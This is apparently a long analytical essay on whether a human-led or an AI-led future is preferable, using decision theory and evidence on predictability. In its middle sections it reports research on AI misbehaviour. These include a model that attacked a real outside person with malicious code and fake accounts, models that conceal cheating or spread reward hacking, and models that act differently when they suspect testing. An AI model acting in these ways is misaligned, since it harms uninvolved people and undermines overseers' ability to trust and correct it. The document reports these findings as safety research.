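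A toy model from the same discussion provides a clearer reason to favour people. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values. Humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours, and weights them equally, so your values get a weight of one in a thousand in a human-led future. An AI system picks its values at random from the million and also weights them equally. However many sets it picks, the expected weight on yours is one in a million, because picking more raises the chance of including yours but lowers the weight each set gets. The thousandfold difference comes from assuming that AI values are a random draw, which is unlikely for systems that learn from human writing. In the model, a future is also better only insofar as it reflects your current values, whereas Barnett was asking about welfare in general.

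One participant guessed that human control would be about four times as valuable as AI control, and that control by the participant personally would be three times as valuable as human control. If these guesses are right, then by the participant's standards it matters almost as much which people are in charge as whether people or AIs are.

In a 2018 post, the researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AI systems would make good successors to humanity. He rejected the idea that people should be happy with whatever their AI "descendants" choose to do. AI systems may resemble companies as much as children, and an automated company could spread through space simply to maximise its profits. *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI* is a later response to Christiano's post.

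Christiano thought some unaligned systems might be worth trusting, and gave a deliberately implausible example. People would simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own. They would then test whether its members would treat another civilisation well in the same position, and hand over control only if they passed. A critic objected that predicting how an unfamiliar society would use its new power might be as hard as aligning an AI system.

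The example shows how much the word "unaligned" covers. The simulated civilisation and the profit-maximising company are both unaligned, but nobody should expect them to produce equally good futures. In a related point about Barnett's view, Greenblatt argues that if people really would leave most of the possible value unused, they should be excited about voluntarily giving most resources to a carefully made AI successor.

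### Differences between human-led futures

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that AI systems would probably go on building a growing civilisation after a takeover, even if they killed everyone. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the long run must therefore judge the AI civilisation to be worse than the human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make that judgement while refusing to say whether a future dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China. He thinks human-led futures probably differ dramatically in value, even if, as some people believe, they are much more like one another than like any AI-led future.

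The worst human-led futures could be very bad and last a long time. Like Davidson, MacAskill worries that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic. Death has always limited how long a dictator can rule, but technology could remove that limit. A ruler like Stalin might live on as a digital copy, fill the government with more copies of himself, and have later generations designed to approve of the regime.

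The earlier example, which gave H a narrow spread, leaves all this out. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a cruel dictator takes over, producing a future worth −40, while the chance of a future worth 20 falls from 50% to 45%. H's expected value drops from 30 to 27, which increases A's lead from 7 points to 10. H's variance rises from 100 to 331, still far below A's 2,081, but someone who chose H because it was sure to be worth at least 20 would no longer have that reason.

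MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third. Most of that reduction would come from settling questions such as who controls the first advanced AI systems and how countries divide up outer space, rather than whether humanity goes extinct or loses power to AI. If this one researcher's judgement is roughly right, asking only whether people or AI systems are in charge misses much of the uncertainty about the future's value.

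### Whether futures cluster at two values

Some people think the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or close to some very high value, a view MacAskill and Guive Assadi call Dichotomy in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). If Dichotomy is true, people can only change how likely each of the two outcomes is.

Dichotomy would make the choice between human-led and AI-led futures much simpler, because the option with the higher expected value would always be better, however risk-averse the person choosing was. Suppose a bad future is worth 0 and a good one 100, and that a human-led future has a 5% chance of being good while an AI-led one has a 30% chance. The AI-led future has a higher variance (2,100 versus 475), but that is no reason to prefer the human-led one. The AI-led future has first-order dominance because its chance of a good result is higher and its bad result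 is no worse.

MacAskill and Assadi reject Dichotomy as part of an argument against Maxipok, a rule proposed by Bostrom. Under this rule, people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential. MacAskill and Assadi split an action's effect on expected value into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the average value of the futures that avoid it, with catastrophe worth 0. If an action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, expected value changes by (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

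In their example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the government adds 1 point by preventing extinction and takes away 5 by making the future worse, yet it is still the better choice under maxipok.

The same calculation applies to a handoff. Suppose it lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90% to 80% but raises the average value of the futures that avoid it from 20 to 30. The extra danger subtracts 2 points and the better futures add 8, a net gain of 6, but someone who looked only at the chance of catastrophe would reject the handoff.

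One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi think this is too optimistic. A dictator might learn what is right and not care, or avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded. People with vast wealth might run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest on their ideals, but those ideals could be mistaken. They might, for example, build endless temples to a favourite god. Another argument is that value has an upper limit and many futures would come close to it, but this depends on a disputed theory of value.

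A third argument is that any use of resources other than the best is almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that other likely uses with positive value are, on average, less than a thousandth as good as those close to the best. The evidence is mixed, and MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next most intense. But studies of perception usually find that sensations grow much more slowly than the stimuli that cause them. Human experience may also be a poor guide, since evolution didn't shape people to be as happy as possible.

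Even if the third argument is right, different groups might control different parts of the future. If groups controlling 30% of all resources made the best use of them and the rest produced almost nothing of value, the future would be worth about 30 out of 100. If some of the other groups created enormous suffering, it could be worth less than zero.

Uncertainty about Dichotomy also weakens the case for it. Someone who gives equal weight to a theory on which futures cluster at two values and another on which they are spread out should see a fair chance that the future's value will fall in between. This doesn't hold if the best futures would be far better on the first theory, since that theory would then largely determine the average. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that the same reasoning favours ever more extreme theories, until the expected value of the best use of resources is no longer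 finite.

Without Dichotomy, a higher chance of a near-best future no longer guarantees dominance. An AI-led future could be more likely to be near-best and also more likely to be worse than nothing, as A is.

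## Evidence on how predictable people and AI systems are

History supports the view that a human-led future is more predictable than an AI-led one, but only for some kinds of human rule. The view is plausible because people have governed one another for thousands of years, whereas developers replace their best AI models every few months. This is why H had a much smaller variance in the example of H and A.

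### How much depends on who rules

Countries often change leaders when the economy is doing badly, so faster growth under a new leader doesn't show that the leader caused it. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy. Jones and Olken compared each country's average growth in the five years before and after the death, and checked whether the changes were larger than ordinary ups and downs would produce.

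The variance of the changes in growth after leaders' deaths was about 31% higher than it would have been if leaders made no difference. This implies that a leader whose quality is one standard deviation higher adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, enough to make a country about 16% richer after a decade. The estimate assumes that successive leaders are no more alike than any other two, and if they are more alike, the true effect is larger. Growth sped up after some deaths and slowed after others, so the average change was close to zero. Neither the leader's age nor time in office predicted which would happen.

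The effect came from autocracies, where a one standard deviation increase in leader quality raised annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. It was especially strong where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken found no detectable change in growth after the deaths of democratic leaders. Democratic leaders may differ in aims and abilities as much as autocrats do, but have less freedom to act on those differences.

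Other economists doubt that good and bad leaders explain why growth in autocracies varies so much. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, found that growth varied far more within the terms of individual leaders than between one leader and another, especially in autocracies. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, then estimated the contribution of every national leader since 1950 and found that few were statistically significant. These findings are compatible with the study of leaders' deaths, because leaders can matter as a group even if growth is too erratic to show which ones helped. But they are hardly evidence that people are predictable, since citizens may watch a leader for years and still not know whether the leader is good for growth.

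The comparison between autocracies and democracies is based on much more data. Knutsen's *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (2018) used records from 184 countries, some going back to 1789, to calculate how fast income per person grew in each country in each decade.

| Yearly growth in income per person, averaged over a decade | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0% | 2.4% |
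| Standard deviation | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Growth at the 10th percentile | −1.6% | 0.1% |
| Growth at the 5th percentile | −2.7% | −0.5% |

At −2.7% a year, an economy shrinks by about a quarter in ten years. Democracies have both higher average growth and a narrower spread, so a risk-averse country would face little trade-off in choosing democracy, although the fastest growth also occurs in autocracies.

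Some of the difference may come from other features of autocratic countries. Knutsen also compared each country with itself at other times, controlling for income and year. In that comparison, autocracy raised the chance that the economy would be shrinking five years later by about 5 percentage points, against an overall chance of 34%. Growth also tended to vary more from year to year under autocracy, but this link was weaker in the within-country comparison, and on one of two measures of democracy it was no longer statistically significant.

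Growth over a decade is a poor measure of the value of a whole future, but the pattern still matters for H. People who find human rule predictable may be thinking of leaders whom voters, courts and parliaments can stop. A human-led future in which a few people held power would lose that protection. Death has also limited how long rulers stay in power. In Mozambique, for example, growth averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel and 2.4% after his death. If technology removed that limit, such a future could be worse than the records suggest.

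### How far moral values have moved

Growth figures don't measure what people value, which has changed a great deal. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1789, and no country's law recognises it today. Some changes have taken less than a lifetime. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who approved of marriages between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021.

Someone in 1958 who expected American attitudes to stay roughly the same would have been badly wrong by 2021. People were in charge throughout that period, so keeping people in charge doesn't preserve the values they have now. Some values have presumably changed much less, such as parents' concern for their children, but those values don't determine how a civilisation should treat strangers, animals or digital minds.

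Most people today regard these two changes as progress. That is some evidence that human values improve over time, but it's weaker than it looks, because people judge the changes by values the changes themselves produced. Almost any lasting change would look like progress to people who grew up after it.

### Whether AI systems have stable preferences

AI systems could in principle be easier to predict than people, since researchers can give a model the same choice thousands of times. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used long series of forced choices between statements to argue that large language models develop stable values as they get bigger.

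*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a stricter test. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. For instance, a model that would rather protect a forest than a museum should still choose the forest when it is larger and has more of whatever made it worth protecting. Even the most capable models often failed these tests, and more capable models didn't seem to be more coherent. Both findings could be right, because a model's choices might fit a single ranking fairly well but change in odd ways when one option gets better.

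Stability also depends on what researchers vary. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models' answers to questionnaires written for people shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the answers on offer. Preferences that researchers infer from many choices are more stable, and persist across translation into seven languages, different phrasing and the addition of unrelated text. But those changes affect only the form of a question. An AI steward would face much larger changes, such as new kinds of work, new powers and other agents.

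Further training can also change how a model behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several studies in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks went on to cheat on unrelated ones. In other studies, models penalized for cheating learned to conceal it. So a developer who retrains a steward to fix one fault can't assume that its other behavior will stay the same, or that the fault is gone because it no longer shows.

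### Systematic and inconsistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* measured how much of AI models' error came from inconsistency (variance) rather than systematic mistakes (bias). The researchers gave models from 2025 each question or task, usually one with a known right answer, at least 30 times. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, the share of error that came from inconsistency rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

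Larger models weren't reliably more consistent in their mistakes. In one family of models, the inconsistent share of error fell with size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a goal. As these models grew, their systematic error shrank faster than their inconsistent error, which suggests they learned the goal sooner than they learned to follow a long path towards it.

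The inconsistent share of a model's error can rise even as the model becomes more predictable overall. Suppose an old model has a total error of 20, of which 12 is systematic and 8 is inconsistent, and a new model has a total error of 5, of which 1 is systematic and 4 is inconsistent. The inconsistent share has doubled from 40% to 80%, but the new model has less of both kinds of error.

The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that systematic error could still dominate if developers reward the wrong thing in training, because a more capable model would get better at doing what was rewarded. The tests had clear right answers, so they couldn't show how often this happens with goals that are hard to specify.

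### What models say and what they do

An incident in July 2026 is more worrying evidence of systematic error. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone outside the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs, and that the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic builds into its general releases.

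Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, each indicating that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it went back to its task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 samples in 25.

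Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked when they said an attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. People often act against their own moral views too, but the finding still undermines a natural way to predict an AI steward's behavior, which is to ask it which actions would be wrong.

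The models' mistakes were also one-sided, which random mistakes would not have been. Whenever a model gave a clearly invalid reason for its view of whether the target was real, the reason favoured the target being simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training to complete tasks causes it, though their evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic also found biased reasoning in related incidents, along with a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. These findings fit poorly with the expectation that failures will resemble accidents. Yet because Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in most of the original runs, it was hard to predict when it would go wrong, though its justifications were more predictable.

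In a larger experiment with 100 simulated scenarios, one model's behavior was a poor guide to the next model's. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

These rates should be interpreted with caution. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so their improvement may not carry over to situations that don't look like tests. GPT-6 Astra usually said that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were real. All the scenarios were cybersecurity exercises, where the task is to attack something.

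### Errors that copies share

An AI-led future would probably involve many copies of a few models, so it matters whether their errors cancel out. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to find out whether cheating spreads among them. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code and fail.

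Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw the rejected work still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The agents in these networks were copies of one model with the same instructions, so differences in their behavior came mostly from what each had seen. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them, and no agent cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Behavior also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

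In these experiments, the agents that behaved worse were slightly more consistent. Agents that broke the rule 94% of the time scored about 0.77 on the consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use, compared with about 0.74 for agents that followed it 93% of the time.

Copies of a model gain less than people do from deciding together, even without contagion. Suppose 101 people vote on yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose 101 copies of a model vote, and each is also right 60% of the time overall. Each copy has an 80% chance of being right on two-thirds of the questions, but only a 20% chance on the remaining third, where the model has a systematic bias. The majority will almost always be right on the first group and wrong on the second, so voting raises accuracy only from 60% to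 about 67%.

*The Hot Mess of AI* reports an experiment with the same pattern. Averaging a model's answers over several attempts reduced the inconsistent error in proportion to the number of attempts but didn't change the systematic error. Averaging is much harder when each attempt is an action that nobody can undo. Using models from different developers would help if they made different mistakes, but studies cited in the paper suggest that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

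People's errors only partly cancel out. A vote among slaveholders, for example, would not have ended slavery. But people grow up in different places and have different interests, so if they are free to disagree, their mistakes are probably less alike than those of copies of the same AI system.

### Conduct under greater power

Good behaviour today is weak evidence about what a steward would do with far more power. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios, and Opus 5 tried in only 1% of runs. But when Järviniemi and colleagues examined the models' reasoning, they found that Opus 5 mostly stopped because the attack was harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles. A model with more power would face fewer obstacles, so if the written reasoning is accurate, which is hard to verify, only Opus 5's record should reassure anyone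 considering a handoff.

The same problem affects judgements about people. Economic growth changes little when democratic leaders die, but this doesn't show that those leaders would have governed alike without courts or elections. The inference is even weaker because the people who escape such limits are often the ones who most wanted to.

Predicting what a steward would value after long reflection is harder still. Someone who prefers A to B, but chooses B over an improved A, could become consistent by giving up the original preference or by accepting the improved A. Their present choices don't determine which they would do. Ajayi and colleagues found such conflicts in the most capable models, and people have many of them too, so there could be many reasonable ways to make the current values of a human or an AI steward consistent, each leading to a different set of values.

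Historians have studied many people who held almost unchecked power over a country, but no AI system has yet been in that position. This justifies a wide range of estimates for an AI-led future. A human ruler with an obedient AI workforce would also be new, so the records of past dictators don't justify a narrow range for that future.

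## Arguments for ranking futures by expected value alone

In the example of H and A, a risk-neutral person chooses A because its average is higher, and ignores its wider spread. Some arguments for choosing this way appeal to consistency and apply even to a choice people make only once. Others depend on good and bad luck cancelling out over many choices, so they are harder to apply to a choice of steward.

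### What consistency requires

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, derives a rule for ranking options from axioms, which are conditions that consistent choices should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* states the axioms as conditions on which options are permissible. Only the possible outcomes and their probabilities matter, and a small enough change in the probabilities can't make a forbidden option permissible. A permissible option stays permissible when other options are removed. If two options are both permissible, adding more options can't rule out only one of them.

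The sure-thing principle, a version of what economists call the independence axiom, is the axiom that matters most for spread. It requires people to compare two options only by the circumstances in which their results differ. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a natural disaster will end civilisation, whoever is in charge. The choice between H and A makes no difference if the disaster happens, and is the same as before if it doesn't. So anyone who prefers H to A should still prefer H after learning of this risk.

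So each outcome contributes to an option's merit according to its own value and probability, regardless of the option's other outcomes. A's outcome of 90 can't count against A just because it is far from −40. Rules that subtract variance break the axiom, as does Buchak's theory, which lets people give worse outcomes more weight than their probability.

It is a mathematical theorem that anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if each outcome had a number, called its utility, and the best option were the one with the highest expected utility. The theorem doesn't determine what the utilities are. The person described earlier, who counted every point below 20 twice, in effect gives A's three outcomes utilities of −100, 0 and 90, and H's two outcomes utilities of 20 and 40. A's expected utility is 26 and H's is 30, so this person satisfies every axiom and still picks H.

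Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, warns against confusing the claim that consistent people maximise expected utility with the claim that people ought to maximise expected moral value. The first is true only because of how expected utility theory defines utility. The second is a moral claim, which the theorem behind that theory doesn't prove.

The missing step is what the philosopher John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that the best prospect is the one with the greatest expectation of good (*Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, 1992). The hypothesis is automatically true on a scale built from gambles, like MacAskill's, but it needs an argument if the numbers measure how much good each future contains.

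### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi offered one in 1955, by considering how an option's value for each person relates to its value overall. His theorem has four premises:

1. The ranking of options by how good they are for any one person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of options by how good they are overall satisfies the axioms too.
3. If two options are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. If one is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, because it judges options before anyone knows how they will turn out.
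4. It makes no difference which person gets which life.

Broome's *The Coherence of Good* (1991) defends the first two premises. Together, the four premises imply that the best option has the highest expected sum of everyone's utilities. A two-person example shows how this rules out a dislike of spread. The numbers are utilities, and a fair coin decides the result.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Total |
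|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Ann 10, Bob 10 | Ann 0, Bob 0 | 20 or 0 |
| Opposite fates | Ann 10, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 10 | 10 |
| No gamble | Ann 10, Bob 0 | Ann 10, Bob 0 | 10 |

Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 10 or 0 under both shared fate and opposite fates, so by the third premise those two options are equally good. By the fourth, Ann having 10 and Bob having 0 is exactly as good as the reverse, and by the axioms a coin toss between two equally good results is as good as either of them. Opposite fates is therefore as good as no gamble, and so is shared fate. This means that a coin toss between a total of 20 and a total of 0 is exactly as good as a certain total of 10.

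For civilisation, this means that a risk everyone shares is no worse than the same risk taken separately by each person. Many people would disagree and choose the gamble in which Ann and Bob have opposite fates, because it guarantees that one of them does well. But they then have to say that this gamble is better overall, though it is better for neither Ann nor Bob. Someone who thinks the survival of humanity or its culture matters apart from the welfare of individuals can say this, and will reject the third premise.

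The numbers in the table are utilities, so the theorem may not concern welfare at all. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report the economist Amartya Sen's view that Harsanyi's result is about utilitarianism only "in a rather limited sense". Suppose a person's welfare is the square of their utility, so that a utility of 10 is a welfare of 100 and a utility of 5 is a welfare of 25. A coin toss between a welfare of 100 and 0 is then only as good for Ann as a certain 25. For Ann and Bob together, a coin toss between a total welfare of 200 and 0 is only as good as a certain 50, whereas a risk-neutral ranking would value it at 100.

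*Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) traces this objection to the view that the utilities are ordinal, meaning they show which gambles are better but not by how much. *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (Greaves 2016) replies that "well-being" never referred to one precise quantity that the utilities could fail to match. If that's right, Harsanyi came as close to establishing utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask.

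Even if Sen is right, shared fate and opposite fates are equally good, because each person's chances are the same in both. A cautious person can give extra weight to A's outcome of −40 because it is so bad for the individuals living in it, but the theorem rules out a further penalty for their suffering together. If welfare counts by its square root, an extra unit does more good for whoever has less, so someone who is cautious about individual lives must also favour the worse off. Broome considers this link between attitudes to risk and inequality remarkable.

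### Fairness and possible people

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that tossing a coin to decide who gets the 10 seems better than giving it to Ann, because the coin gives Bob a chance. If so, the "opposite fates" gamble is better than no gamble, although the axioms imply that the two are equally good.

The objection blocks the derivation, but it doesn't support preferring a narrower spread in the total. Shared fate is still as good as opposite fates, so it is now better than no gamble, even though no gamble has a certain total. If Ann and Bob could each have 5 for certain, each would find that exactly as good as an even chance of 10 or 0. By the third premise, a certain total of 10, shared equally, is therefore still no better than an even chance of 20 or 0. Others, who care about equality in the final result, may prefer shared fate to opposite fates because nobody ends up with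 less than anybody else, and shared fate also has the wider spread in the total.

One reply to Diamond is to treat unfairness as part of the outcome. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and says this explains why lotteries are fair. When Ann and Bob have equal claims to something indivisible, equal chances give both claims some satisfaction. Ann winning it in a lottery is then a different outcome from Ann simply being given it, so the sure-thing principle doesn't require anyone to treat the two as equally good. But if any feature of how a result came about can be part of the outcome, the principle rules out very little.

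The bigger problem for choosing a steward is that Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population. H and A would probably contain almost entirely different people, and vastly different numbers of them. If every 0 in the table meant never existing, shared fate would be a coin toss between a world with two people and an empty one, while opposite fates would guarantee a world with one. The argument still works if an even chance of existing counts as good for a possible person. Otherwise, there is nothing to compare under the third premise. Philosophers and economists have extended the theorem to populations of different sizes, but the extensions need extra assumptions about the value of creating people.

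Harsanyi's proof also assumes that the probabilities are objective and known to everyone, which isn't true of a handoff to AI. But the theorem applies even if the choice is made only once and can't be reversed. Someone who accepts its premises, and extends them to possible people, therefore has a reason to ignore how widely the possible outcomes vary when choosing between human and AI leadership.

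### Many independent choices

Arguments from the long run are aimed at people who don't accept risk neutrality. Zhao imagines 1,000 people with a deadly disease. One treatment programme has an even chance of saving everyone or no one, and another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the 400. But if health agencies faced 100 independent choices like this, always choosing the risky programme would have about a 97.2% chance of saving more people in total than always choosing the safe one.

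Over a series of independent choices, the expected total grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of that number. In a single choice, A has a 60% chance of turning out worse than H. Over 100 such choices, the chance that always choosing A gives a lower total than always choosing H falls to about 7%.

Zhao argues that everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse will prefer a long series of choices with higher expected values to a series of safer ones. The choices needn't be identical, but their risks must be independent, and no single choice can have much higher stakes than the others.

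Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, uses this kind of reasoning against Buchak's theory. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Buchak's theory can explain both answers. With typical risk aversion, the single bet is worth −$25, and a hundred of them are worth more than $4,000. But people face risky choices throughout their lives, and Thoma argues that if they consider all of these together, following Buchak's theory leads to nearly the same choices as ranking by expected value. If they may consider each choice alone, their decisions will depend on how they group their choices, and the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

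A preference for a whole series doesn't settle what to do on one occasion. A risk-averse person who reaches the last choice in the series will want the safe option. Knowing this, they will also want the safe option in the choice before, and so on back to the first. Zhao proposes resolute choice, which means picking the best long-term plan and keeping to it even when a single step looks unattractive. Zhao makes a parallel argument for groups, in which each person follows the rule that would give the best prospects if everyone followed it.

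Stefánsson's *Longtermism and social risk-taking* applies the argument to governments. One example is a policy with an even chance of gaining 2 units of welfare or losing 1. A moderately risk-averse planner values one such policy at −0.25 and rejects it, but values a bundle of three independent ones at about 0.09 and accepts it. If the three policies all succeed or fail together, the planner values the bundle at −0.75.

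A serious problem for a handoff is that its risks aren't independent. Copies of one AI model share their goals, so transferring a thousand institutions to them would be one large gamble rather than a thousand small ones. Zhao makes a similar point that if people are unsure which moral theory is true, making many choices won't average out the error, because the same theory is true every time. Some of A's spread comes from this moral uncertainty, since the value of a civilisation that follows its AI steward's moral views depends on whether those views are right.

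The choice of steward could also outweigh all other choices, an exception Zhao accepts. It could be one of the last large choices people make. After a handoff, there would be no long series of human decisions in which good luck could make up for bad. Stefánsson excludes gambles with catastrophic outcomes for the same reason. A planner who expects a hundred more of the policies above has an expected gain of 50 units from them. An even chance of gaining 2 units or losing the whole series has an expected value of 1 − 25 = −24, so even a risk-neutral planner should refuse it.

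Stefánsson's argument may fail for less dramatic harms too, if nobody can stop them. In the 1990s Sweden opened publicly funded education to private providers. According to Stefánsson, most experts now think the reform did more harm than good, but the companies that profit from it have lobbied successfully to keep it. AI companies, or the AI systems themselves, could have a similar interest in preventing people from reversing a partial handoff.

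In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson accepts part of the long-run argument and proves that theories of risk aversion often rank options the same way as expected value when people face enough choices. But the number of choices needed can be large. In one example, a charity can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. If utility is the square root of the number cured, the risky option becomes better only after 2,540 repetitions. If utility rises with the logarithm of the number plus one, it takes about twice as many. And some risk-averse people never come to rank options by expected value, however many choices they face. These are people whose willingness to take a gamble doesn't depend on what they already have.

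Larger stakes make the disagreement last longer. However many ordinary choices a person will face, there is some choice with stakes high enough that even a moderately risk-averse person should prefer the safer option. Wilkinson's examples include a leader deciding whether to start a war. The choice between a human-led and an AI-led future is clearly another such case. Defenders of the long-run argument might object that these cases are rare, but Wilkinson replies that having the right theory matters most in these cases.

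### Uncertainty about everything else

A risk may also matter less, even in a one-off choice, when people already face much larger ones. Stefánsson's planner, who values the single policy at −0.25 on its own, might expect society's total welfare to be around 100 units but think it could be as low as −5 or as high as 205. The planner would then value that future at 62.03 without the policy and 62.27 with it, and so would accept the policy.

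In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) generalizes this idea. Someone choosing a pension fund cares about their total wealth at retirement, which also depends on assets that the choice doesn't affect. Similarly, someone who cares about the total value in the world is unsure how much value there will be apart from what their choice affects. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty. With enough background uncertainty, an option with a higher expected value can gain first-order dominance over its rival, so even very risk-averse people should choose it.

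The wider the background uncertainty, the less A's extra spread adds to the spread of possible totals, while A's higher average still shifts the whole range up by 7 points. If the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a bell curve, A dominates H once the background's standard deviation reaches about 197 points, nearly twice the distance between an empty future and the best feasible one. If the background follows a bell curve, A never dominates H, however wide the curve, because extremely low totals are always more likely with A.

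Dominance is also harder to achieve when an option's higher average comes from a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Tarsney counts this as an advantage, because it lets people refuse such gambles without becoming timid about ordinary ones. Tarsney also defends the conclusion that events in distant galaxies could affect what anyone ought to do here, while admitting that it looks implausible at first.

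For most choices, such as which charity to support, uncertainty about humanity's long-run future can count as background uncertainty. But choosing between human-led and AI-led futures decides that long-run future, so the only background uncertainty left is about value in the past or elsewhere in the universe. This could easily exceed 197 points if there are a great many other civilisations, but may fall far short if there are none.

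Tarsney's result also requires the background to be independent of the choice and of how it turns out. That might not be true if other civilisations build AI systems in similar ways, because a handoff that went badly here would then be evidence that others had gone badly too.

### Correlated choices elsewhere

A one-off choice might also be part of a long series if other civilisations make similar choices. This depends on evidential decision theory, which evaluates an option using the probabilities a person would have after learning that they had chosen it. Under its rival, causal decision theory, only the effects of the choice matter.

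Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. A person can take one closed box, or take that box and another containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would leave the $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking just the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the money is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the box.

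Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that evidential decision theory makes people risk-neutral in moral choices. The universe probably contains a great many agents who think alike and face similar decisions, so a person who takes a risk gains evidence that these agents take similar risks. If good and bad effects matter equally wherever they happen, the person is in effect choosing for all of them, and the gambles average out. This holds even if some agents think differently, as long as similar agents outnumber those who tend to do the opposite.

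With a finite number of agents, sufficiently risk-averse people can still reject ranking options by expected value. Wilkinson's stronger argument uses cosmological theories on which the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many such agents. Total value might then be infinite whatever anyone does, so Wilkinson compares the value within a sphere around some starting point as the sphere grows. With probability 1, the option with the higher expected value produces more value in every sphere beyond some size. No ordinary theory of risk aversion recommends an option that is sure to turn out worse. Wilkinson thinks even a 0.1% chance that there are infinitely many such agents is enough to justify ranking options by expected value.

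Of the long-run arguments, this one comes closest to covering a choice of steward, because although humanity may choose only once, countless other civilisations might face the same choice. Their results would average out only if they were independent enough. Wilkinson allows some dependence but assumes that it fades with distance, so that results here are almost independent of results very far away.

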